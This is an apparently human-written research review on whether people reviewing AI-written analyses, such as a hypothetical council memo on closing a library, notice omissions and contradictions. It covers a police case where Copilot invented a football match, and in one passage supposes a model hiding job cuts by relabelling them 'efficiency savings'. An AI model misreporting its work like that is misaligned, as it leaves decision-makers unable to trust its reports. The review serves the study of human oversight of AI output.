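Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice omissions from diagrams that sort the ways a thing can go wrong into branches. Their trees showed why a car might fail to start, with four to eight main branches, including one for all other problems. Deleting a branch doesn't make real cars more reliable, so a reader who notices that ignition faults are missing should attribute more failures to "all other problems". But according to *Fault Trees*, people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out".

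They may not have forgotten the missing faults. The categories on such a diagram are ambiguous, and a reader who sees no branch for the ignition might count a faulty ignition switch as a battery problem. She would then attribute few failures to "all other problems" without having overlooked anything.

People may also spread their estimates over whatever branches they see. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch into two made that kind of fault seem more important. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, similarly reports that people generally judge a hypothesis more probable when its components are spelled out. Someone who starts by giving every visible branch an equal share will seem insensitive to a missing branch, no matter how much she knows about cars.

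Both explanations weaken the experiment as evidence about memory, but the problems they describe could also affect the library memo. If the memo has a heading for "vulnerable residents", the officer may assume it includes people without internet, while the councillors take it to mean the frail and elderly. As a result, nobody works out where people without internet would go to fill in a benefits form, even though nobody has forgotten them. And if the memo divides the savings into five headings but puts every affected resident under one, the savings may seem more important than they are.

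### Feeling well informed with half the facts

An officer who felt that the memo was incomplete could ask around, even if she couldn't say what was missing. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) examined whether people can rely on that feeling, using a decision much like the council's. The 1,261 participants, all in the United States, read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could stay where it was and hope for rain, or merge with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral piece of information. The others read the neutral piece and the three arguments for only one side.

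People with four pieces of information rated it as just as adequate as people with seven did. The difference was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval about ±0.02). They also felt equally competent to decide. But their decisions depended heavily on which side they had read. Of those who read both sides, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who read only the case for it and 23% of those who read only the case against. People with partial information were slightly more confident in their recommendation, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65.

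Half of the people with one-sided articles then read the missing arguments. About a third of them changed their recommendation, which brought both groups close to the 55% among people who had read everything from the start. An earlier experiment by the same team had similar results. The participants probably had no strong views about an imaginary school, and Gehlbach and colleagues suspect that people would be less likely to change their minds on a subject they already cared about, as many library users do.

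Gehlbach and colleagues expect some readers to call the result obvious, because the participants had no way of knowing that anything was missing. That is fair, but the officer is in much the same position with the residents. All the groups reported some remaining questions about the school, but their ratings were about the same whether they had four pieces of information or seven. If the officer had a similar feeling, she could infer very little from it about whether the memo has a gap.

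Feeling informed may be a slightly better guide outside the laboratory. *Perceived versus actual understanding of combination therapies and biomarker-driven treatment*, a survey of European cancer patients, compared how well informed patients felt with what they said their doctors had told them. Of 985 patients who answered both questions, 254 (26%) felt adequately informed even though they said their oncologist had never discussed combining treatments. Feeling informed was weakly associated with having had the discussion. Some of the 254 may have had cancers for which combining treatments made no sense, and so not have needed the discussion.

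### Knowing that the evidence is one-sided

The officer may know that the memo argues for closure and try to allow for it. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people can do this. Students read short legal cases and estimated how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides' arguments, had sided with the plaintiff. Some students read only one side's arguments, and the researchers repeatedly told them so.

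The missing arguments were easy to guess. In one case, a union official sued a drugstore that had him arrested when he insisted on talking to staff on the shop floor. Everyone read a background paragraph saying that the union contract allowed the store to move such conversations to a back room, so a student who read only the official's arguments could have worked out the store's reply.

Students who read only one side didn't allow enough for the missing one. Those who read only the plaintiff's side predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, those who read both sides predicted 11.3, and those who read only the defendant's side predicted 9.5. When the researchers used longer arguments, delivered on video by actors playing lawyers, the averages were 12.6, 9.9 and 7.7. Students with one side also gave narrower ranges around their estimates, which suggests they were more confident, although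 their estimates were generally less accurate.

The bias seemed largest when the two sides were evenly matched and both persuasive. This pattern comes from only six cases, but if it holds, a memo on a closure would mislead a reviewer most when there are strong arguments on each side.

The last experiment is the most useful for review. Before estimating the votes, half of the students had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This question reduced the gap between the estimates of students who saw the plaintiff's side and those who saw the defendant's from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students who answered it rated the unseen side as almost equally strong, at 2.8 on a scale where 3 meant equal. Brenner and colleagues infer from this rating that the bias came mainly from failing to consider the other side carefully.

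A reviewer may therefore have the knowledge to fill a gap but not use it without a prompt. Listing the considerations before opening the memo, or reading it from a stakeholder's point of view, may therefore help. But Brenner and colleagues measured predictions about votes and didn't ask anyone to write down the missing arguments. A student could give the other side due weight without being able to name any of its arguments, whereas the officer has to name the residents so that the council knows whom to consult.

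### What the older experiments can predict

Suppose the officer can list 45% of the groups she would agree are relevant, about the same share as in the student studies. She may still be able to detect more than 45%.

Her detection rate could be much lower than this, because the model may leave out the same groups that she forgets. Suppose the closure affects ten groups, and she has an 80% chance of thinking of each of the five obvious ones and a 10% chance of thinking of each of the five obscure ones. Her average is 45%. But if the memo omits only the five obscure groups, she can expect to notice just 10% of the gaps. If it omits only an obvious group, her chance of noticing is 80%. To estimate her detection rate, we therefore need to know which groups the model tends to omit.

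The Seagate interviews show that some items are much easier to think of than others. Two of the 39 objectives came up in nine of the 12 interviews, while three came up in only one. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they and their reviewers plausibly overlook many of the same things, but none of these experiments tests that.

The memo could also help her, since reading that residents can renew their books online may well make her think of the people who can't. An officer who has worked on ten closures may know which groups to look for, although the executives' lists were incomplete despite their experience. But the MBA students were listing their own aims, and a stranger's needs may be harder to imagine.

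The experiments that asked for lists also don't measure false alarms, so they can't distinguish a perceptive officer from one who names forty groups.

The experiments found, across different decisions and kinds of participant, that people recognise far more considerations than they can list, and that feeling well informed is poor evidence of being so. Both findings seem likely to apply to reviewers of AI-generated analyses, though the exact percentages probably don't.

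### Who decides that a group was missing

When no document mentions a group or consideration, people can dispute whether its omission belongs in a study's answer key. Nearly everyone in a town has some stake in its libraries. The owner of the café next door would lose some customers if a branch closed, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a two-page memo should mention him. A researcher can start with any groups the law requires a council to consider, but someone has to decide which others to include.

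Researchers could get around the problem by borrowing Bond and colleagues' method and letting each reviewer set her own standard. After the officer finishes her review, the researcher shows her a long list of groups and asks which ones the memo should have covered. If she ticks residents without internet but hadn't mentioned them in her review, she missed them by her own standard, and no expert has to overrule her. The weakness is that ticking a box takes little effort, and few officers would leave the one for disabled residents blank while a researcher was watching.

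Using a panel of experts makes the standard less dependent on one person's judgment, but a small panel will still miss things. The published counts from the Seagate interviews imply that three executives chosen at random would together have named about 72% of the 39 objectives on average, with only a one in four chance of including the executive who mentioned society. An answer key with such gaps would count some correct answers as false alarms.

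The order in which experts work also matters. Only one of the twelve executives named society unaided, so a researcher who kept only the groups most experts named would have dropped it, even though the executives accepted it once they saw the combined list. It is better to pool everyone's suggestions first and then have each expert judge whether each group matters, so that a group isn't left out because it is hard to think of.

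Some disagreement will remain after that. Suppose ten experts judge whether the memo should have covered each of three groups it leaves out. Nine say yes for the residents without internet, four for shift workers who can visit only in the evening, and one for the café owner. A reviewer names the residents and the café owner.

| Rule for the answer key | Gaps found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that most experts want | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 |
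| Groups that any expert wants | 2 of 3 (67%) | 0 |
| Each group counts by its number of votes | 10 of 14 votes (71%) | 0 |

A study that reported only one of these figures would hide how much the result depends on the rule. Publishing the votes would let readers apply their own rule, and a separate count of the gaps that nearly all the experts agree on would give a figure that few people could dispute. Experts can still agree on something false, as when ten professionals with broadband at home decide that residents without internet are a minor matter, so the panel should include people from the groups that the decision affects. Reviewers will also name groups that the panel never discussed. Before counting these as false alarms, the researcher can ask the panel about them without saying where they came from.

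### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters

In preparing advice in 2025, the British force West Midlands Police included an error from an AI tool and failed to hear from an affected group. On 16 October, a safety advisory group in Birmingham followed the force's recommendation that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get no tickets for a match at Aston Villa. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gave the preliminary findings of the police inspectorate, which Cooke led at the time. Officers prepared the advice, so it was not an AI-generated analysis.

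The AI's confirmed part is small. A written report that the force gave the group on 24 October referred to a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. An interviewee told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reported that the chief constable had denied that the force used AI, but later admitted in a letter to MPs that Copilot was the source. The group had decided on the ban eight days before this report, and the police briefings before that decision didn't mention the invented match.

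The AI's part may have been larger. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Cooke attributes the exaggerated picture of Amsterdam partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, and doesn't link it to Copilot.

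The officers themselves failed to consult local Jewish representatives until after they had recommended the ban. The force had spoken to regional and national representatives of the Jewish community through a charity, the Community Security Trust. It said that it had limited contact out of respect for religious holidays, but Cooke rejected this explanation. In December, West Midlands Police's *CC WMP Letter to Sarah Jones MP* (2025) claimed "extensive community engagement prior to the fixture". But the fixture was on 6 November, three weeks after the decision, so engagement before the match could still have come too late to affect the advice. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that the force had missed a chance to hear from people who had no objection to the match and might have seen the Maccabi fans differently.

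The force didn't have to think of the missing group unaided, because a representative of the trust had warned it that he didn't speak for the local community. The case is therefore stronger evidence that people can fail to act on a gap after someone has pointed it out than that they fail to notice gaps themselves. It also doesn't show that Copilot caused the failure to consult. In an August update, the police conduct watchdog said it was still investigating the former chief constable and four others (IOPC, 2026).

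The inspectorate's final report recommends new guidance under which members of safety advisory groups would declare any use of AI and have a person verify its output, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). Someone who verified each statement in the October report would probably have caught the nonexistent West Ham match by checking a list of past fixtures. But they could have approved every other sentence without asking whether the force had spoken to Birmingham's Jewish residents.

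## Noticing that an analysis contradicts itself

In three experiments, people who were asked to look for contradictions missed 35%, 43% and 64% of them. The officer could therefore miss the one in the memo, which includes both a promise that all staff will keep their jobs and savings from cutting six posts. This ought still to be the easiest of the memo's flaws to find, because both statements are in front of the officer.

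### How a contradiction gets past a reader

Markman (1979), in *Realizing that you don't understand*, studied whether children in grades three to six notice inconsistencies in what they read. She concluded that to notice one, a reader has to take in and store both pieces of information, draw any inferences they require, hold both in mind and compare them. The children could do these things but didn't do them spontaneously.

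The officer has to go through the same steps. Suppose the promise to staff is in the memo's first paragraph, and a row in the table on the second page reads "establishment reduction, 6 posts". She has to know that this phrase means cutting six jobs, remember the promise, and realise that both statements concern the same people.

Then she has to avoid explaining the conflict away. If she assumes the posts are vacant without asking, she may approve the memo with the contradiction still in it. Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, had people read short paragraphs containing contradictory statements, and many failed to notice. In a later recall test, those people often remembered only one of the two statements or neither, or they had explained the contradiction away. Otero and Kintsch suggest that such readers believe too strongly in their overall interpretation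 of the text or in what they already thought. An officer who has decided by the second paragraph that the closure is painless may barely notice the six posts.

The number of possible comparisons is also large. If the memo contains 60 statements, there are 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs to compare. Checking them all at five seconds a pair would take almost two and a half hours. A memo with twice as many statements would have 7,140 pairs, about four times as many.

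Nobody reads like this. *Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) describes a theory in which each new sentence automatically brings related information to the reader's mind, and she checks the sentence against it fairly superficially. This saves a lot of work, because the two items in most of the 1,770 pairs are unrelated. But if "establishment reduction" doesn't remind the officer of the promise to staff, she won't make the comparison that would reveal the contradiction.

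### Contradictions between neighbouring sentences

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, tried to make contradictions easy to find. They gave 94 psychology students short texts on inflation, the Black Death and politics in the media, and told them that a text could contain contradictions and that they should search for them. An experimenter first went through a practice text and explained its two contradictions. The students could take as long as they liked, and any contradiction was always between the last two sentences of a text.

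Each student read one sound text and two contradictory ones. Half of the students read one-paragraph texts, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. Glenberg and colleagues also varied the wording of the last sentence. In the text on politics, for example, the next-to-last sentence said that voters' party loyalties and preferences kept changing. One version of the last sentence then offered an explanation for "this stability in the opinions of the electorate". Readers who see "this" look back for the stability it refers to and find the opposite. The other version said that confusion discourages people from taking part in politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions". Here the stability is the conclusion of a new argument, so readers have less reason to look back.

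| Length of text | Conflicting information presented as | Found the contradiction | Missed it but felt they understood the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Already known | 42 of 47 (89%) | 3 of 47 (6%) |
| One paragraph | New | 32 of 47 (68%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs | Already known | 30 of 47 (64%) | 11 of 47 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs | New | 18 of 47 (38%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |

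The students found 122 of the 188 contradictions (65%). Adding two harmless introductory paragraphs lowered the detection rate a lot, even though the contradictory sentences hadn't moved. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that a longer text gives readers more ideas to connect a new sentence to, so they are less likely to connect it to the one it contradicts.

The students with longer texts showed no sign of being more cautious about calling something a contradiction. Extra caution should have led to fewer false alarms on the sound texts, but they raised more, at a rate of 30% compared with 17% for those with shorter texts. Longer texts give more opportunities for false alarms, but the rates were still 19% and 15% when counting only those in the last two sentences.

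The memo resembles the case in the bottom row of the table. Other material surrounds the contradiction, and the memo's row about the six posts presents them as a new fact, without referring back to the promise. The contradiction would be much harder to miss if that row read "savings from these protected jobs".

The students also rated how well they had understood each text, from 1 to 4. Those who found the contradiction gave a 3 or 4 in 80% of cases, and those who missed it did so in 68%. A manager who asked the officer whether the memo made sense to her would therefore learn little if she said yes. Mazzitelli, Maturano and Macías (2007), in *Estrategias de monitoreo de la comprensión en la lectura de textos*, had 57 school and university students in Argentina read a physics text that said warm air rises and, in the next sentence, referred to the warm air that had come down. These students'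 ratings of their own understanding were also often a poor guide to how well they had understood.

Glenberg and colleagues think that readers assume they are following a text until they run into a problem, such as an unfamiliar word. This is usually sensible, but a reader who misses a contradiction notices no problem, so she finishes the text believing she has understood it.

### Remembering a fact without noticing the conflict

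Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. In their first experiment, Frick and Schüler had 180 people read 20 short stories, one sentence at a time, and judge whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. In one story, two friends in a park see men playing a card game. After a passage about other things, one friend wants to go back to the chess game. People marked 57% of these contradictory sentences as inconsistent. In consistent versions of the stories, where for example the men had been playing chess, people wrongly marked the same sentences only 4% of the time.

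After reading all the stories, people took a surprise memory test in which they chose from four answers what game the men had been playing. Among those who had read the contradictory version without pictures, 78% chose either the card game or "both", but only 56% had marked the sentence about chess as inconsistent. So in at least a fifth of cases, a reader had not marked the sentence but still chose one of those two answers. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, but many people seem to have remembered the first fact without using it to notice the contradiction.

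Frick and Schüler based their experiment on one in *Text validation* (Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit, 2023), in which participants missed nearly half of the inconsistent sentences. In a separate experiment with the same stories, people read the inconsistent sentences more slowly than the consistent ones. Apparently a contradiction can briefly disrupt people's reading without their becoming aware of it. A reviewer who notices that she is rereading a line in a memo might do well to ask why.

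Placing a picture of the card game above the sentence that mentioned it made no difference, although Frick and Schüler had expected pictures to help. In two further experiments, some of the stories mentioned only "a game" and only a picture showed which one, and people missed even more of the conflicts in those stories. The same could happen when a chart in a memo conflicts with the text, although readers may well study a chart more closely than an illustration in a story.

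### Distance, background knowledge and instructions

The promise and the table are a page apart. There is little evidence that distance makes contradictions harder for adults to find, though it seems obvious that it would. Glenberg and colleagues varied the amount of text before the contradiction, but not the distance between the conflicting statements. *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading* cites earlier work for the claim that children find it harder to notice inconsistencies when the conflicting statements aren't next to each other. Frick and Schüler's readers missed 43% of contradictions with about 70 words in between, while Glenberg's students missed 62% of those between adjacent sentences in the hardest condition, but the texts and tasks differed too much to conclude that distance helps readers find contradictions.

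Knowing the subject can help reviewers notice contradictions. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text* tested how well children detect statements that conflict with something they may already know, and statements that conflict with another part of the text. Children caught familiar falsehoods more easily than contradictions about unfamiliar things, but the difference disappeared when the subjects were equally familiar. Similarly, an officer who knows that the branch employs exactly six people will immediately understand what "6 posts" means.

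But if Otero and Kintsch are right that trust in prior beliefs can hide a contradiction, knowledge could also make a reviewer more likely to miss one. Suppose the officer knows that the council has promised its unions there will be no redundancies this year. She may read "6 posts" and assume they are vacant, whereas a newcomer would have asked about them.

It is harder to say how much it helps reviewers to know that they should look for contradictions. In two earlier, unpublished studies by Glenberg and colleagues, students read a 1,600-word text on perception without being told to look for contradictions. The last marked passage contradicted something the earlier text implied. Over 90% of the students were confident that they had understood this passage, and in the second study, which included interviews, none reported noticing the contradiction. The detection rate was 65% in the main experiment,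 where students were told to look for contradictions, but the researchers had also shortened the texts and stated both sides of each contradiction outright, so the instructions may explain only part of the improvement.

Human reviewers can't be relied on to catch every contradiction. Frick and Schüler's participants had to give a verdict on every sentence, which is more than managers usually ask of reviewers, and they still missed 43% of the inconsistent ones.

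### Contradictions in whole documents

The closest test to reviewing a memo is *CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023), a collection of news articles, stories and Wikipedia articles, about half of which contain a planted contradiction. The longest document has 2,200 tokens, or roughly 1,600 words. GPT-4 wrote the contradictory statements, and software kept only those that fitted smoothly into the text. Two people then checked that each altered document contradicted itself, with the relevant statements highlighted for them.

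Other people then read 75 contradictory documents and 75 sound ones, with one reader per document and no highlighting. They had to say whether the document contradicted itself and, if so, quote the evidence. They flagged 27 of the contradictory documents, a detection rate of 36%, and 10 of the sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 13%. They quoted the planted contradiction in only 20 of those 27. The human detection rate with correct evidence was 27%, a little lower than GPT-4's 35% on the same documents.

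With only 75 contradictory documents, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 47%. The paper doesn't report how much time the readers had or how hard they tried, so a motivated officer might do better. Li and colleagues suggest that people lose track of details in a long document. This explanation is supported by the finding that people could confirm a contradiction once the two statements were highlighted for them.

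| Study | Task | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glenberg and colleagues | Search one to three paragraphs | 65% of contradictory texts | 17% to 30% of sound texts |
| Frick and Schüler | Judge every sentence of a short story | 57% of inconsistent sentences | 4% of matching consistent sentences |
| Li and colleagues | Judge a whole document | 36% of contradictory documents | 13% of sound documents |

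The false-alarm rate in the middle row is low partly because it is measured per sentence. People wrongly marked only about 1% to 2% of the other sentences in the stories, but each story has about 15 sentences. If mistakes were independent and occurred at a rate of 1.5% per sentence, about one consistent story in five would contain at least one false alarm, which is in line with the other two studies.

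Some of the false alarms in ContraDoc may also have been correct, because Li and colleagues treated the original documents as free of contradictions, and published documents often aren't. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on 50 computational linguistics papers from a public archive. It suggested 196 inconsistencies, and the researchers judged 136 to be real ones that the papers' authors had missed, an average of almost three per paper.

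The researchers made those judgements themselves, and they had picked half of the papers because the authors had already corrected at least one inconsistency in a later version, so other papers may have fewer. The count also doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many inconsistencies the authors fixed before releasing their papers. If they had fixed thirty for every three they left in, their detection rate would be about 90%. Still, authors evidently leave contradictions in documents they know better than anyone else. Models also found five inconsistencies in late drafts of Lovering and colleagues' own paper.

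### Conflicts between numbers, facts and arguments

More than half of the inconsistencies that financial experts planted for Lovering and colleagues' test involved numbers. In one, a municipal document gives a town's "free cash" as $32,813,163, while the table beneath gives $38,813,163. The figures differ by one digit, which amounts to six million dollars. A reader who remembers the first figure only as "thirty-something million" will not notice the difference without checking one figure against the other.

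Another planted error is in a table of school enrolment, where the five rows add up to 5,208 but the listed total is 5,155. Comparing statements in pairs would never reveal this contradiction, because it appears only when someone adds up all five rows. This kind of checking needs arithmetic more than insight, but it is slow. Experts told Lovering and colleagues that checking the consistency of the tables in one long financial report took four hours on average.

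Readers can notice a factual conflict, like the chess game and the card game, only if they know that the two descriptions can't both fit. Conflicts about time may be particularly hard. *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* reports that even the expert adult readers who rated the study's stories were less accurate on inconsistencies of time. In a memo, a staff consultation on job cuts might start in June although the cuts take effect in May, and each date would look ordinary on its own.

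A memo can also contain arguments that undermine each other. Suppose it says that closing the branch will harm few people because hardly anyone uses it, and later that the central library will gain enough of the branch's visitors to justify opening on Sundays. Both claims support closure, and they may share no words and appear under different headings. The officer has to notice that the first argument depends on the branch having few visitors and the second on it having many. Without figures, she can't be sure that the two strictly contradict each other, since the same number of visitors might be small enough for the first argument and large enough for the second.

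This kind of contradiction is probably the most important in an analysis that weighs options, and none of these experiments measured how often adults notice it. ContraDoc includes contradictions about causes and opinions, but Li and colleagues broke down the results by type only for the models, which did better on contradictions about numbers than on those about opinions.

A memo can report conflicting claims without contradicting itself. If the finance department expects six job losses and the union expects nine, the memo is right to mention both. *Conflicting but close* (Saux, Britt and colleagues, 2016) draws on the theory that noticing a discrepancy makes readers pay more attention to who said what. A language model that condenses such a passage could easily drop the names and leave only the two figures, which would turn a useful disagreement into a contradiction. The officer would then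 have to open the file to find out what had happened.

### What people do when they notice

Noticing a conflict seems to make people more careful with an AI's answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people used a language model's responses to answer factual questions. They relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether those answers were right or wrong. But they relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies, so an inconsistency can partly offset the misplaced trust that an explanation creates.

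This is encouraging, although people can rely less on an answer without knowing what is wrong with it. Someone with a factual question can discard a suspicious answer and look elsewhere, but the officer has to work out whether the promise or the table is false, because the council needs to know what will happen to the staff.

A language model can also contradict itself across separate answers to the same question. The officer could ask it for two memos and find a promise to keep all staff in one and a cut of six posts in the other. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one or more AI-written passages that answered the same question. When the passages were inconsistent, people thought less of the AI's abilities but understood the information better. The gain in understanding was clearest for those who read two passages rather than three.

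We shouldn't apply this result directly to contradictions within one text. A reader given two passages on the same question already knows that they concern the same thing and has a reason to compare them. Within a single memo, she has to find the contradictory pair among 1,770 possible pairs. Also, if two memos disagree, one of them may be entirely correct, and the officer can try to find out which. A memo that contradicts itself can't be entirely correct, so the council can't adopt it as it stands.

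### Why a consistent memo can still be wrong

A memo that doesn't contradict itself may still be entirely false. If the model wrongly writes that visitor numbers have halved, it may repeat the claim in the summary, use it to calculate the cost per visit, and cite that cost as the main reason for closing. These statements agree only because the model carried its mistake through the text, but a reader could easily find the repetition reassuring.

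How much the officer learns from finding no contradiction depends on how often flawed memos contain one and how well she spots them. Suppose 30 of 100 memos are flawed and half of those contradict themselves. If she finds 36% of the contradictions, like the readers in the ContraDoc test, she will catch about 5 memos. Even with no false alarms, about 25 of the remaining 95 are flawed, or 26%, which is hardly better than the 30% she started with. If she found every contradiction, 15 of the remaining 85 would still be flawed, or 18%.

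Agreement between separate answers is weak evidence for a similar reason. If the officer asks the same model for a second memo and again finds the claim that visitor numbers have halved, both memos may contain the same misreading of a table in the file. She would learn more by checking the table.

Removing a contradiction can make a memo worse. When the officer sends hers back and points out the conflict, the model can either correct the promise in the summary or keep it and relabel the six posts as "efficiency savings". Both versions will read smoothly, but with the second, the council will vote for closure believing that nobody will lose a job.

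## How AI authorship, style and length affect scrutiny

An AI label, a more confident tone or greater length can change how closely reviewers scrutinize a memo, even when its flaws are the same. Most studies of these features tested whether people accept wrong answers. Two of the experiments included contradictions but none planted an omission, so the evidence on whether reviewers notice missing groups and considerations is mostly indirect.

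### The AI label

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work that had been wrongly graded 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four of five answers correct, which deserved an 8, while others saw work with only one correct, which deserved a 2. A list next to the work showed which answers were correct. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the 5 came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system, then asked them all what grade they would give.

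Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by three points. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague were off by 1.39 points on average, and those who thought it came from an AI were off by 1.59, which is 0.20 points (14%) more. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimate that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average error under the colleague label.

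When the 5 was too generous, teachers were off by 1.93 points when it was labelled as a colleague's grade and by 1.81 when it was labelled as an AI's. This difference was not significant, but its interval, −0.63 to 0.41, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, a combined analysis of both scenarios found a significantly larger effect for harsh grades.

The 22% comes from average grades, so it doesn't show whether fewer teachers corrected the error. An average gap of 1.5 points could mean that half of the teachers left the 5 and half gave an 8, or that everyone gave 6.5. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an account of the study from one author's university, nevertheless describes teachers as significantly less likely to correct a harsh grade from an AI. The AI label also accounts for only a small part of the uncorrected error. Teachers who thought a colleague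 had given the harsh grade still left almost half of the three-point error in place, although they only had to count the correct answers on a list.

The task is a little like finding a contradiction, because the grade conflicted with the list beside it, as a total in the library memo might conflict with the rows above it. But Goulas and colleagues asked for a grade, not a search for conflicts, and they left nothing out of the list.

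It is less clear why the label had this effect. Megalokonomou's explanation, in the Monash account, is that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". In the paper's analysis, teachers' views of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the effect. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both scenarios, so it is hard to see how the AI label could have made them defer by raising their opinion of the grader. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their grades, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. The evidence for the effect itself is stronger, because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

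If people read strictness as competence, a memo that recommends closing a library might get less scrutiny than one that recommends keeping it open, because cuts can sound more rigorous, but nobody has tested this prediction.

The teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, and they rated the practice as slightly unethical. People can say they distrust AI in general and still defer to a particular output, so a council that chooses its most sceptical officer to review AI memos might not get the scrutiny it expects.

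Other experts rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. But giving an AI less weight is not the same as scrutinising its work. A radiologist who moves every prediction a little closer to her own view reduces the effect of the AI's mistakes and its correct answers alike, without identifying either. The officer can't adjust a memo this way, because a promise that staff will keep their jobs can't sensibly be accepted in part.

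The radiologists also treated the AI's predictions and their own information as independent. The officer could make the same mistake if she reads the file, forms the impression that few people use the branch, and then finds the same conclusion in the memo. She may count the memo as a second opinion, although she and the model drew on the same documents and a gap in them would distort both conclusions.

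*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) is the study of labels closest in subject to a council memo. It was a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans, using messages about public policies. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, the messages changed people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert, and most participants believed the labels. This suggests that an AI label won't by itself make councillors more resistant to a memo's case for closure. It doesn't show that anyone missed a flaw, because a sound argument ought to persuade people.

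### Warnings and confident wording

As well as labelling a memo's author, a council could print a warning that the memo may be wrong. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested such a warning on answers from GPT-3.5, now an old model. They prompted it for three answers to each question, one accurate, one with a subtle invention and one with a blatant invention. When the question was what colour the sun is when seen from space, the accurate answer was white, the subtle invention was pale violet, and the blatant one was neon green, with talk of a secret kept by space agencies.

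The 419 participants each rated 18 answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of them, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

| Answer | Average rating without warning | Average rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle invention | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatant invention | 2.56 | 2.30 |

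The warning lowered the ratings of the false answers and barely changed those of the accurate ones, so it did not make people suspicious of everything. But the effect was small, and it was larger for the blatant inventions, which people already doubted, than for the subtle ones, where reviewers most need help. Even with the warning, people rated the subtle inventions slightly above the middle of the scale.

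Nahar and colleagues asked participants to give ratings rather than mark errors, so these figures can't be converted into detection rates. The experiment also had no omissions or planted contradictions. A warning about inaccurate information might prompt the officer to check names and figures in the memo, but it gives her no particular reason to look for people the memo leaves out. A warning that the analysis may have left people out might work better for omissions. In the Monash account, Megalokonomou doubts that general warnings are enough and thinks people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail.

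A memo's wording can also weaken the effect of a warning printed above it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked people to mark errors in AI-generated texts that varied in assertiveness. People were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive texts. The study used an earlier generation of models, but the result is about readers, who have probably changed less since then.

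This finding concerns false statements and may not apply to omissions in the same way. Suppose the memo includes the claim that it "considers every group the closure would affect". The officer could test the claim by listing the groups, or she could take it as a sign that someone has already checked. A note that the memo covers only the groups in the file would point her towards the gap, but none of these studies tested such wording.

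### Polish

If a memo arrives with headings, a table and no spelling mistakes, a reviewer may treat it as finished. *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, has some evidence on this. Anthropic used its own models to search 9,830 conversations from one week for 11 kinds of user behaviour. In 1,209 of them, Claude had produced an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

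In these conversations, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely than in the others to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning. This is the only study of the features in this section that measured anything like noticing an omission.

Nobody varied how polished the outputs were, so the difference may have other causes. Anthropic suggests that factual precision may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, and that users may check their documents elsewhere, for example by sending a draft to a colleague. The council officer would do most of her checking outside the chat, so a study like this would record her as not checking.

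Another possible explanation is that users who got an artifact had less missing context to identify later because they had explained more at the start. They were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to give examples. "Missing context" could also include things the user had forgotten to tell the model, which is different from a stakeholder missing from a memo.

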